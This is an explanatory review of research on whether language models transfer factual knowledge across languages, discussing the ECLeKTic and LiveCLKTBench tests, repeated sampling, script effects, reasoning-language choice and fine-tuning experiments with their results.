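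The stricter test would require only a model's written answers, not its probabilities. Researchers could therefore run it on current closed models if they had enough questions that the models still get wrong.

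## Questions whose answers are documented in only one language

A model that gives the same answer in several languages may have learned the fact separately in each one. ECLeKTic, a test that Google researchers released in 2025, is designed to avoid this problem by using questions about facts that probably appeared in only one language in the model's training data.

### How ECLeKTic works

Goldman and colleagues used the July 2023 editions of Wikipedia in 12 languages as a stand-in for training text: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For each language, they sampled 100 articles that had no equivalent in the other 11, excluding very short articles and those with fewer than 100 views in 2023. For example, the article on Tobias Meister, the actor who dubs Brad Pitt, existed only in German.

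Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators discarded questions that gave away the answer or tested general knowledge, and added context a foreign reader would need. For instance, they changed a Hebrew question about the TV show *Survivor* to one about its Israeli adaptation. The questions were then machine-translated into the other 11 languages, and a second group of annotators corrected the translations or discarded questions that could not be translated. This left 384 questions, ranging from 16 originally in German to 64 originally in Hindi.

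The models answer from memory, without web search. A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then checks each answer against the Wikipedia passage, translated into the language of the question. ECLeKTic has two scores, which count every combination of a question and a target language:

overall success = combinations correct in both source and target language ÷ all combinations

transfer score = combinations correct in both ÷ combinations correct in the source language

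Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 German questions correctly in German, and 39 of those 60 correctly in Korean. Its overall success is 39% (39 of 100), and its transfer score is 65% (39 of 60). The 40 questions it missed in German lower only its overall success, since a model cannot transfer what it never learned. Overall success is therefore the model's accuracy in the source language multiplied by its transfer score.

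### The first results

Goldman and colleagues tested eight models that were current in early 2025. The last column below is overall success divided by the transfer score, which gives the accuracy in the source language:

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 62.3% | 56% |
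| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1% | 38.9% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

When the four closed models knew an answer in the source language, they also gave it in another language about two times in three. That is far more often than one would expect if the models stored a separate copy of each fact for each language, provided the facts really were missing from text in the other languages. It is also well below the rate expected from a single record that worked equally well in every language. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since a model can miss a question once and answer it correctly the next time. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) examines this possibility by asking each question repeatedly.

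In April 2025, Goldman and colleagues reported an overall success of 52.6% and a transfer score of 77.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures imply a source accuracy of 68%, only about 4 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Pro's, so most of the improvement was in transfer.

### Alphabets and hints

Transfer depended heavily on the pair of languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it was lowest from Portuguese to Japanese (23.5%) and highest from German to Indonesian (100%). The 100% comes from fewer than 16 questions, but transfer between Indonesian and the other languages that use the Latin alphabet was about as high, although Indonesian is unrelated to them. The alphabet therefore seems to matter more than the language family.

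Bajpai and colleagues found the same pattern across 20 newer models. On ECLeKTic, the models' average score, adjusted for how hard each question is in the source language, was 79.1 between languages that share a script and 61.7 between languages that don't. Script made almost no difference on school mathematics or academic multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that it matters for factual questions because the model has to match a name in one language with the same name in another.

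Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from articles in other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time. This may be because the model has trouble recognizing foreign names in Hindi letters or writing the answer in Hindi. The questions based on Hindi articles may also concern topics that other languages cover better than Wikipedia suggests.

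To find out why models fail, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly useful hints:

| Added to the question | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from another language | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| Name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| Source language and original title of the article | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The original passage | 94.3% | 96.0% |

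The name of the source language is the most interesting hint because it usually reveals little about the answer. It raised the transfer score by almost 8 points, so the model must have had some of the missing facts but failed to retrieve them without the hint. The article's title is harder to interpret. When a question is about the article's topic, the title gives the name in its original spelling, which could help the model retrieve the fact. But for the question about Brad Pitt, the title "Tobias Meister" would be the answer.

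When given the original passage, the model could nearly always answer in the other language. It evidently understood the questions and could write the answers, so most of its failures without the passage came from not recalling the fact. This result does not show whether the model lacked a record of the fact shared between languages or had one but failed to retrieve it.

### Newer models and written reasoning

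In 2026, Bajpai and colleagues ran ECLeKTic on newer closed models, with a majority vote of judges from three companies instead of a single Gemini judge. Source accuracy here is the accuracy in the target languages plus the gap they report between the two:

| Model | Source accuracy | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 51.1% | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70.0% | 74.7 |
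| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 67.0% | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 66.0% | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 43% | 44.9% | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 78.0% | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 66% | 68.0% | 74.2 |

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* lists 43.7% and 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on two groups of languages, far below the 77.0% that Google reported.

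The Gemini models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Without this reasoning, the transfer score of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 21 points, while its source accuracy fell by only about 8 points. Around 96% of the reasoning on questions in the target languages was in English. Bajpai and colleagues did not see the models translate whole questions into English, but a model that writes a Japanese name in Latin letters while it reasons may recall the fact more easily.

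A high transfer score is therefore weaker evidence about a model's internal representations if the model reasons in writing, because it may switch languages in its written reasoning, where each word can prompt the next. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 68.0% with minimal reasoning is more relevant to Anthropic's claim than its 78.0% with the usual amount.

### Does a missing article mean missing text?

ECLeKTic is evidence against separate copies of a fact in each language only if a missing Wikipedia article usually means that the model was trained on little or no text about the fact in that language. Goldman and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that models may learn about the topics elsewhere. A fact can also appear in an article on another subject. For example, a page about Brad Pitt could mention Meister even if Meister has no page in that language.

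There is reason to doubt some of the questions. One of the German questions asks which country AFN Bremerhaven, a radio station for American forces that began broadcasting in 1945, was in. English Wikipedia now has an article about the station. Either the selection process missed that article or someone wrote it after July 2023, but either way, English text about an American station probably existed already. The answer is also easy to guess, since a model only has to know that Bremerhaven is a German city.

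Another question is when Kreeda Bharati, an Indian sports organization, began. Indian newspapers covered the organization in English well before 2023, and very likely in Hindi too. Not every article would mention the founding year, so a model could still have seen it in only one of the two languages. But two examples out of 384 cannot show how common such problems are.

It is possible to estimate how common they would have to be. Suppose a model shares nothing between languages. It correctly answers 90% of the questions that its training text in the target language covers, and 10% of the rest by guessing. If the text covers a share L of the questions, then a transfer score of 65% requires:

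0.90 × L + 0.10 × (1 − L) = 0.65, so L = 69%

The 90% and 10% are invented, but 90% is high for topics this obscure. Under these assumptions, the target languages would have to cover more than two-thirds of the facts that the test treats as missing. That seems too high for pairs like Hebrew and Indonesian, but it may not be for English. The 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese would require only 17% coverage, so stray documents and lucky guesses could explain most of the successes there.

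Goldman and colleagues also made a version of the test from popular articles. From each language's Wikipedia, they took the 200 most-viewed articles that were missing in at least one of the other languages, and tested only the languages without an article. People are more likely to write about popular topics outside Wikipedia, so if such text in the tested languages were helping the models, scores should be higher on this version. The transfer score rose from 65.0% to 67.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, barely changed for GPT-4o, and fell from 60.8% to 56.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lack of a consistent rise is mildly reassuring, but the two versions' questions may differ in other ways, and both versions rely on Wikipedia to determine what is missing.

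Researchers who control the training text can run a better test. Oji and colleagues removed all Persian text about the people in their questions and found a transfer score of 39.9% from English to Persian, against a floor of about 26%.

### Testing models on recent events

Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCLKTBench*, avoided the assumption about Wikipedia by using facts newer than the model's training data. They collected films, music releases and sports results from at least six months after that data ended, asked the model to summarize each item, and discarded any it seemed to know. They then trained the model on documents in one language about the remaining items and tested it in other languages with four-option questions.

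Their experiment covered 80 items from January to August 2025 and five languages: English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. It used open models of moderate size, four of which Goldman and colleagues had also tested. The transfer scores were much higher than on ECLeKTic:

| Model | ECLeKTic | LiveCLKTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.9% | 64.1% |
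| OLMo 2 7B | 17.2% | 56.7% |

Guessing explains part of the difference. If a model picks one of the four options at random whenever it fails to transfer a fact, it will be right in a quarter of those cases. Qwen's 74.7% would then correspond to real transfer of about 66%, and OLMo's 56.7% to about 42%. Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing it, the models had just studied the documents in up to five passes, and three of the five languages use the Latin alphabet. Hidden coverage in the target languages cannot explain the difference, because it would raise the ECLeKTic scores.

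Some questions may be easy to guess without the documents. One asks for the recurring theme in a pop song's lyrics and includes "love and longing" among the options. Baseball scores are much harder to guess, and the models did transfer less in sports than in music or films. Transfer was lower in sports even though a score like 5–1 looks the same in every language, so the spelling of the answers cannot be the main reason for the transfer.

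Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Chinese, which Guo and colleagues attribute to linguistic distance. However, they cannot separate the effect of distance from that of script with these languages, because English, French and Spanish are related and share an alphabet. The results for Indonesian in ECLeKTic suggest that script matters more than distance.

### Which explanations survive

If a model correctly answers in Korean a question that only German sources cover, and it could not have guessed the answer, that is strong evidence against the view that it stores a separate copy of each fact for each language. LiveCLKTBench provides firmer evidence for the same conclusion because the researchers know which language the new facts came from, but it covers only open models.

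Neither test rules out an English pivot, since a model could store the fact about Meister in an English-like form and retrieve it when asked in Korean. However, ECLeKTic reports that Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts from Japanese to Chinese better than to most other languages, which a pure English pivot would not obviously explain. The many written characters that Japanese and Chinese share are a better explanation.

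Shared spelling cannot fully explain this transfer, because much knowledge also transfers between scripts. To answer the question about Brad Pitt in Korean, a model has to connect the Korean spelling of his name with the German one and then write "Meister" in Korean letters. It could do this by transliterating, without any language-independent feature for Pitt himself.

Questions about dates, which make up about a fifth of ECLeKTic, help rule out guessing because a name rarely reveals an exact year. One asks when the Sarwadharma inscription, an artifact from Java, was made (1269). In a check of their judges, Bajpai and colleagues found that models answered 31.4% of the date questions correctly in the source language and 23.1% in the target languages. The models therefore kept most of their source-language accuracy in the target languages even where guessing is difficult, although some of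 the dates may have appeared in target-language text.

### Does transfer improve with size?

Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to about 72 billion parameters. Overall success rose with almost every increase in size. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points as the model grew another fivefold. The largest models improved mostly because they knew more facts in the source language, and they transferred only a slightly larger share of those facts.

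Even those 7 points may not reflect better sharing, since higher accuracy alone can raise the transfer score. Suppose a model has no gap between languages at all. In every language, it answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If each attempt is independent, its transfer score is:

(0.9² + 0.3²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If a larger model raises these rates to 95% and 60%, again with no gap, the transfer score rises by 6 points to 81%, even though sharing was perfect in both cases.

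The adjusted score of Bajpai and colleagues is meant to remove this effect. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the two scores on ECLeKTic were:

| Parameters | Transfer score | Adjusted score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.1% | 48.2 (34.9–61.0) |
| 4 billion | 45.8% | 56.4 (47.0–65.9) |
| 12 billion | 56.2% | 64.1 (56.8–71.4) |
| 27 billion | 58.8% | 63.8 (58.4–69.6) |

The adjusted score suggests that small models share more than their transfer scores imply, and that sharing increases slowly with model size and then levels off. The intervals are too wide to be sure of the exact shape of this trend. Guo and colleagues also found that larger models transferred more, but that the gains shrank with size. In their tests, size helped with films and sports but made little difference in music, where scores were already high.

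Among the newer Claude models, Haiku 4.5 had a clearly lower adjusted score than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which were about equal. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's three lines, so this looks like the same leveling off. But the models come from different generations, and Anthropic does not publish their sizes.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model. The smaller model may well be in the size range where transfer was still improving in Qwen and Gemma. Anthropic also measured shared features, not recall of facts. Features could become more language-independent as models grow without recall improving further, for instance if the main obstacle to recall is matching names across alphabets.

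Results from the Gemma 3 models come closest to a direct comparison of feature overlap and fact transfer. In Karne's Serbian experiment, feature overlap grew considerably from the smallest model to the largest. Over a similar range of sizes, Bajpai and colleagues found a more modest rise in fact transfer, with no gain between 12 and 27 billion parameters. Researchers could measure feature overlap and ECLeKTic scores for the same languages in every model of the series. If overlap kept growing after transfer stopped improving, a flat transfer score in a closed model would be poor evidence that its concepts had stopped becoming more language-independent.

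## Repeated sampling and prompts that switch language

When a closed model correctly answered an ECLeKTic question in its source language, it failed to give the correct answer in another language about one time in three. Some of these failures would occur even if the model recalled every fact equally well in every language, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

The analysis by Bajpai and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers a given question correctly in a share s of its attempts, and s is the same in both languages. If s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, then:

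transfer score = average of s² ÷ average of s = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 67%

GPT-4o had the same score on ECLeKTic. But chance does not explain the whole gap in real models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an adjusted score of only 74.7 out of 100. At that score, if it answers a question correctly in 80% of attempts in the source language, it would answer correctly in about 60% of attempts in the other languages.

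### Missing facts and uncertain answers

To explain the remaining gap, Vihari Piratla and colleagues at Google argue in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* that most failures in the target language come from uncertainty rather than missing facts, and that asking the same question repeatedly can show which is responsible.

One question used by Piratla and colleagues, with Hindi as its source language, is when the Indian sports organization Kreeda Bharati began. The answer is 1992. Suppose a model usually answers correctly in Hindi. If it cannot use this fact in Japanese, its Japanese answers should center on another year, perhaps 1985. If it can use the fact but with less confidence, they should scatter around 1992. Piratla and colleagues call the shifted center bias and the scatter variance.

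They express this as a mixture model. In the target language, the scores that softmax turns into answer probabilities come from one of two places:

with probability π: source-language scores ÷ τ, plus noise

with probability 1 − π: scores with a different center, plus noise

Dividing the scores by a τ greater than 1 brings them closer together, so the most likely answer stays the same but becomes less likely. π is the share of questions for which the two languages have the same center.

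Taking more samples separates the two cases because it reduces scatter but not bias. If the Japanese answers center on 1992, the most common of ten answers will usually be 1992, and agreement with Hindi will rise. If they center on 1985, the most common answer will usually be 1985, and agreement with Hindi will fall, because a single Japanese answer might have been 1992 by chance.

### How uncertainty hides agreement

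Piratla and colleagues also derive lower bounds on a model's confidence in each language, where confidence is the probability of its most likely answer. If confidence is very high in the source language and the centers match, it must be fairly high in the target language too. This effect is easiest to calculate without the noise.

Suppose there are ten possible answers and the target-language scores are half the source-language scores, a scale ratio of 0.5. If the model gives 1992 a probability of 0.90 in Hindi, the other nine years share 0.10. The worst case for the target language is an even split, with 0.011 for each year, which makes 1992 81 times as likely as any rival. Halving the scores reduces this ratio to its square root, 9, so:

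confidence in the target language ≥ 9 ÷ (9 + 9) = 0.50

At a source confidence of 0.99, the ratio is 891, its square root is about 29.8, and the bound is 29.8 ÷ (29.8 + 9), or about 0.77. A small difference in Hindi confidence can therefore become a large one in Japanese.

If the model is at the lower of these two bounds, one Hindi answer and one Japanese answer will match only 46% of the time, although both languages favor 1992. Two Hindi answers would match 81% of the time, so consistency measures that compare one answer per language would record a large gap. But 1992 would be the most common of ten Japanese answers about 91% of the time, so comparing the most common answer in each language would reveal most of the agreement that single answers miss.

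As the bounds predict, the models' preferred answers in the two languages matched more often when the models were more confident in the source language. This weakly supports a common record, because a model with separate copies would also tend to be confident about famous facts in every language.

### How many failures are only scatter?

Piratla and colleagues took ten samples per question from several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. They estimate that the centers match in about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic and about 95% on their other test, a version of MMLU with answer options in a random mixture of languages.

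The ECLeKTic estimate depends on how they decided whether two centers match. The answers are free text in different languages, so they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the embeddings in each language and counted a question as unbiased if averaging more answers brought the two languages closer together. This threshold is too generous, because averaging tends to do that even when the centers differ. For independent samples:

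expected squared distance = (distance between centers)² + (source variance + target variance) ÷ number of samples

In an invented example where each variance is 5, the typical distance falls from 3.2 with one sample to 1.0 with ten if the centers match, and from 3.7 to 2.2 if they are 2 apart. A rule that classifies a question as unbiased whenever the distance falls would put both questions in the unbiased group.

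Requiring the distance to fall almost to zero would separate them, but the embeddings also reflect the language of the answer, so "1992" in Hindi and "1992" in Japanese stay some distance apart however many samples the researchers average. The 90% figure is probably too high, and it is hard to know by how much.

The MMLU estimate doesn't rely on embeddings because the model picks from fixed options, but it is weaker evidence about shared storage. The test covers general academic knowledge in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, and a model could easily have learned such facts separately in each language.

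The best evidence comes from ECLeKTic questions whose answer is a year. As Piratla and colleagues combined more sampled answers, accuracy in the target languages rose. In three of four models, it no longer differed significantly from source-language accuracy with the most samples. Date questions make up only about a fifth of the test, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected, but this result does not depend on the embeddings.

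Repeated sampling also works better than making the model less random. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely words. When Piratla and colleagues set the temperature to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, combining ten answers gave 65% accuracy in the target languages, compared with 70% at the default setting.

Even a clear bias may not mean that the model lacks the fact, because a mistranslated question can lead to wrong answers however often researchers ask it. Piratla and colleagues examined some of the questions whose answers still differed across languages and traced the differences to translation. The Chinese version of a question about a festival called Rock Basement had changed the name to "Rock Cellar", and the Japanese version of the Sarwadharma question asked when someone had "published" the inscription.

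*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) finds the same problem in tasks that require Claude 4.7 to act as an agent. It attributes 34.5% of the gap between English and ten other languages to translation defects. That share was 59% among tasks that Claude never completed in the target language and 12% among tasks that it completed on some runs. Repeated sampling is thus a good way to find suspicious translations, which researchers should check before concluding that the model lacks knowledge.

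### Names as the source of uncertainty

Much of the uncertainty seems to come from names. Piratla and colleagues replaced the names in target-language questions with their spelling in the source language. For Gemini 2.0 models, this closed 60–70% of the gap between the two languages, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The models therefore had many of the facts and could give them in the target language once they recognized what the question was about.

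However, a model may not need to have seen a name in the target language to answer a question about it. One question is which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a hill in India. Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, but models answered correctly in almost every language. Across ECLeKTic, the number of languages in which a name appears online poorly predicted the number in which models could answer. This fits poorly with the separate-copies account, under which a model should do better in languages with more text about the subject.

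In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tried to separate the effect of language from that of script. They tested five open reasoning models on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, adjusting for question difficulty and how well each model reads each language. Accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question used the script of its source language. After adjusting for script, they found no significant further benefit from asking in the source language.

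Bandarkar and colleagues also started each model's written reasoning with the question's main name in its original spelling. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. The gain is much smaller than in Piratla and colleagues' experiment with the Gemini models, but the two experiments used different models and methods. Piratla and colleagues changed the question, while Bandarkar and colleagues gave the name only after the model had read the question in its original form.

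### Asking in several languages at once

If the problem is uncertainty, more versions of the same question should help. Piratla and colleagues tried adding translations to the prompt, leaving out any in the source language or its script so that they could not reveal the original spelling of a name. In another experiment, the model had to translate the question into a language of its choice before answering. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic in the source language, then in the target languages:

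| Model | Question alone | Five translations added | Model translates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1%, 40.5% | 52.4%, 44.7% | 56.8%, 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7%, 46.5% | 57.1%, 50.9% | 66.1%, 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 53.0%, 45.2% | 52.4%, 47.8% | 66.2%, 55.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38.7%, 27.1% | 36.3%, 30.0% | 45.6%, 27.0% |

Adding translations raised accuracy in the target languages by 3 to 4 points and hardly changed it in the source language, so the gap between them narrowed in all four models. This fits the idea that the models already stored the facts but did not reliably interpret the questions.

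Translating first raised GPT-5's accuracy by 13 points in the source language and 10 in the target languages, so it did not narrow the gap. The extra step may simply give the model more opportunity to recall a fact. DeepSeek often failed to follow the instruction, and many of the source-language figures are uncertain by 4 points or more, so the exact size of each gap is unreliable.

### Letting the model choose a language

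Diskind and colleagues studied which language a model should work in. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and wrote every instruction in the language of the question. For a Japanese question, they might tell the model in Japanese to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. The most successful version had the model first identify where the fact came from and which language was most likely to cover it.

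They used ECLeKTic and about 2,000 subjects from CLIKE, the set of facts that Ifergan and colleagues built for their editing experiments. The detailed results were:

| Instruction | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38.4% | 54.6% |
| Reason in the language of the question | 44.6% | 62.1% |
| Reason in English | 47.6% | 66.2% |
| Reason in the source language, named in the prompt | 51.0% | – |
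| Choose a language by the fact's origin | 53.1% | 70.4% |
| 13 attempts in the language of the question | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| 13 attempts, choosing a language by origin each time | 59.3% | 75.0% |

On ECLeKTic, choosing a language by origin raised accuracy by 15 points over a direct answer, and always using English raised it by 9. Reasoning in the language of the question is a fairer baseline, and it accounts for 6 points of each gain. Compared with that baseline, switching to English adds 3 points and choosing by origin adds between 8 and 9.

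Surprisingly, models did better when they guessed the source language than when the prompt named it. Reasoning about a fact's origin may itself improve recall, for example by cueing associations with a country and its institutions. Some of the benefit attributed to switching language could therefore come from this reasoning rather than from the language.

Three examples from Diskind and colleagues show how varied the successes are. When a model reasoned in English about an Italian question, it said that the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied at the University of Buenos Aires. When it chose to reason in Spanish, it correctly gave the National University of La Plata. The fact seems to have been easier to recall in Spanish, and the University of Buenos Aires is a natural guess for where an Argentine lawyer studied.

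The second case was a question in Japanese about which company built the Preconsa district. When the model went through English, it garbled the name as "Prikon" and found nothing. When it went through Spanish, it recovered the name, but the company is also called Preconsa, so the name gave away the answer. The third question was in Portuguese, about a Portuguese drink. The model answered correctly when it stayed in Portuguese and wrongly when it went through English, so this example shows the harm of going through English more than any transfer between languages.

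### Whether voting is enough

The rows with 13 attempts allow a test of Piratla and colleagues' argument that they did not run. If a model's wrong answers scatter around the right one, taking the most common of 13 answers in the same language should raise accuracy a lot. On CLIKE, accuracy did not rise: it was 62.1% for one attempt and 61.2% for the majority vote. A single attempt in a language chosen by origin reached 70.4%.

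Most of the recoverable errors on CLIKE therefore look systematic. The model seems to favor a wrong answer in one language and the right answer in another, which Piratla and colleagues call bias. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since CLIKE uses facts that Wikipedia covers in all its languages and has no source language. Combining free-text answers is also difficult, and a different way of combining the same 13 attempts gave 64.0%. But the result is a reason not to assume that 90% of failures are scatter on every test.

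On ECLeKTic, 13 attempts in the language of the question did raise accuracy, from 44.6% to 50.6%. Here the final step could pick an answer that only a few attempts had given. With the same procedure, 13 attempts in languages chosen by origin reached 59.3%, so on this test too, repetition alone did not match the gain from changing languages.

Diskind and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the 13 attempts was right. On ECLeKTic, this was 71.6% in the language of the question and 81.7% with languages chosen by origin. They warn that these figures may be optimistic. Lucky guesses can inflate them. For the question about Kreeda Bharati, random guessing spread evenly over 30 years would produce the correct answer, 1992, at least once in 13 attempts about 36% of the time. Three or more correct answers in ten attempts would be much better evidence, because such guessing would produce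 them only about 0.4% of the time.

### Consistency beyond accuracy

Switching languages also made answers to CLIKE questions more consistent across languages. To allow for the rise in accuracy, Diskind and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was correct, and calculated how consistent the new method would be if only the sizes of the groups had changed:

expected consistency = Σ (agreement in the group for direct answers × new share of pairs in the group)

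Direct answers agreed 49.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 70.8% when the model could choose a language freely. Higher accuracy alone would be expected to raise it to 66.4%, so accuracy accounts for most of the 21-point rise but not the last 4 points. With a method that combined attempts in all 13 languages, agreement was 74.1%, 6 points above the expected level. Both gaps between actual and expected agreement are statistically significant.

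The test handles accuracy well, but the extra consistency does not show that the languages share a record of a fact. Suppose a model has separate Spanish, French and Japanese records of the same fact. If it reasons in Spanish to answer both the French and the Japanese question, both answers will come from the Spanish record and will tend to match, even when they are wrong.

### Weighing the three accounts

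A failure in the target language is weaker evidence against shared storage than it seems. The model may rank the right answer first but give it a low probability, fail to recognize a name, or need to reason in another language. Researchers who want to show that a model cannot use a fact in Japanese should ask the question repeatedly, check the translation, try the original spelling of the names, and let the model reason in the source language. If it succeeds only in the last case, the model stores the fact but has difficulty retrieving it in Japanese.

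Piratla and colleagues suggest how shared storage could produce scattered answers. A question's internal representation might be the sum of a part that is common to all languages and a part specific to one. The common part would set the center of the answers, and an unfamiliar language-specific part would add noise:

target variance = source variance + σ² × (distance between the language-specific parts)²

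Here σ² measures how uncertain the model's learned connections are. This resembles what Anthropic found in Haiku, where language-specific features are active alongside shared ones. But Piratla and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and did not look inside any model to test it.

A model that stores a separate copy of a fact for each language can produce the same pattern if its copy in the target language is weak. For example, a model that had seen the founding year of Kreeda Bharati a hundred times in Hindi and twice in Japanese might well give scattered Japanese answers that center on 1992. Scatter around the right answer is strong evidence against separate copies only when the model saw no text about the fact in the target language. The success with Pavagadh in languages where the name barely appears online comes closest to meeting this condition. Bandarkar and colleagues' finding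 also counts against separate copies, because a copy for each language should have made the source language better than others in the same script.

The benefit of choosing a language by origin is consistent with a single record that is easiest to reach from the language in which the model learned it. It is equally consistent with separate copies, if only the copy in that language is good. In both cases, the model can find the fact by switching languages in its written reasoning and then translate the answer, so this kind of success is weak evidence about whether the languages are connected when the model answers directly.

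An English pivot explains why reasoning in English helps, but not why other languages often help more. Even for ECLeKTic questions asked in English, accuracy was 49.2% when the model reasoned in English and 56.2% when it could choose a language by origin. The models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested nearly always reasoned in English, and they still lost 12 to 13 points when the script did not match. Neither result should occur if all facts were equally easy to retrieve through English. A weaker version of the pivot account is still consistent with these results. In this version, a model stores facts in an English-like form but needs the original name to find some of them, so writing "Preconsa" in Spanish would help even if the fact were not stored in Spanish.

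## Teaching GPT-4o-mini invented facts in one language

Researchers who question a finished model can only estimate which languages covered a fact in its training text, but they know which language was used if they invent the fact and teach it to the model themselves. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Their experiment is a fairly direct test of Anthropic's suggestion that a model with shared features can learn something in one language and use it in another.

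### Training in one language, testing in others

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 questions and answers about an imaginary future. One asks how people track their health in 2048, and the answer is "genetic analytics". They asked for answers of one or two words and no unusual names, since those are hard to translate, and then used Google Translate to translate everything into 16 other languages. When they translated the results back into English, the topics and answers matched the originals for every language.

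They call a language high-resource if it makes up at least 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and low-resource otherwise. Ten of the 17 languages are high-resource and seven are low-resource. English accounts for 43% of the archive and Zulu for 0.0025%.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini answered at most 2% of the questions correctly in any language. The researchers then fine-tuned it in one language at a time, going through the 100 pairs 12 times. The API updated the model after every pair, about 1,200 times per language. GPT-4o reworded the test questions so that GPT-4o-mini could not succeed just by recognizing a sentence it had seen. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand.

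After training in English, the model answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. Its transfer score from English to Zulu was therefore at most 19 ÷ 97, or about 20%. With only 100 questions, the 19% has a standard error of about 4 points.

Wang and colleagues single out Zulu as the weak case and describe the other languages more generally. Accuracy dropped whenever the test language differed from the training language. Facts taught in another language transferred better to high-resource languages than to low-resource ones, and transfer was easiest between related languages such as Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. The open model Llama 3.1 8B showed the same overall pattern.

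### Is GPT-4o-mini simply bad at Zulu?

A model that can barely read or write Zulu would fail the test no matter how it stored the facts. To see how well the model could do in each language, Wang and colleagues also tested it in the language in which it had been taught the facts. It scored above 90% in high-resource languages and leveled off at around 80% in low-resource ones. It needed eight rounds of training to reach 80% in the low-resource languages, compared with three in the high-resource ones.

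The 80% is an average over seven languages, so Zulu could be well below it:

Zulu = 7 × 80% − 6 × average of the other six

other six at 85%: Zulu = 50%

other six at 90%: Zulu = 20%

The second case is unlikely, though it would explain the whole failure. On a separate test of 50 common-sense questions, the untrained model scored 84% in Zulu, the same as in Mongolian, Turkmen and Scottish Gaelic and only slightly below Tamil, Swahili and Welsh. Nothing suggests that Zulu was much harder for the model than the other low-resource languages, so the model's score after training in Zulu was probably much closer to 80% than to 20%.

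Even so, answering in Zulu is easier after training in Zulu than after training in English, because the Zulu training shows the model the Zulu wording of each answer. After English training, the model has to find the Zulu for "edible landscaping" or "peer-to-peer networks" by itself. The common-sense questions do not test whether it can translate such terms, since their answers are words like "ice" and "four".

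In a second experiment, instead of fine-tuning the model on the new facts, Wang and colleagues put them in the prompt in one language and asked about them in another. The model still had to understand the question and express the answer in the other language, but it did not have to recall the fact from its weights. Accuracy was higher than after fine-tuning.

Zulu accuracy with the facts given in English in the prompt matters most here. If it were, hypothetically, 75%, problems with reading and writing Zulu could explain about 25 of the 81 failures after fine-tuning, and the other 56 would be failures to recall the facts.

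Other work supports the distinction between using a fact and recalling it. Gemini 2.0 Flash could nearly always answer ECLeKTic questions across languages when it was given the original passage. In tests on open models, *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* found that transfer improved as the researchers supplied more of the knowledge a question required.

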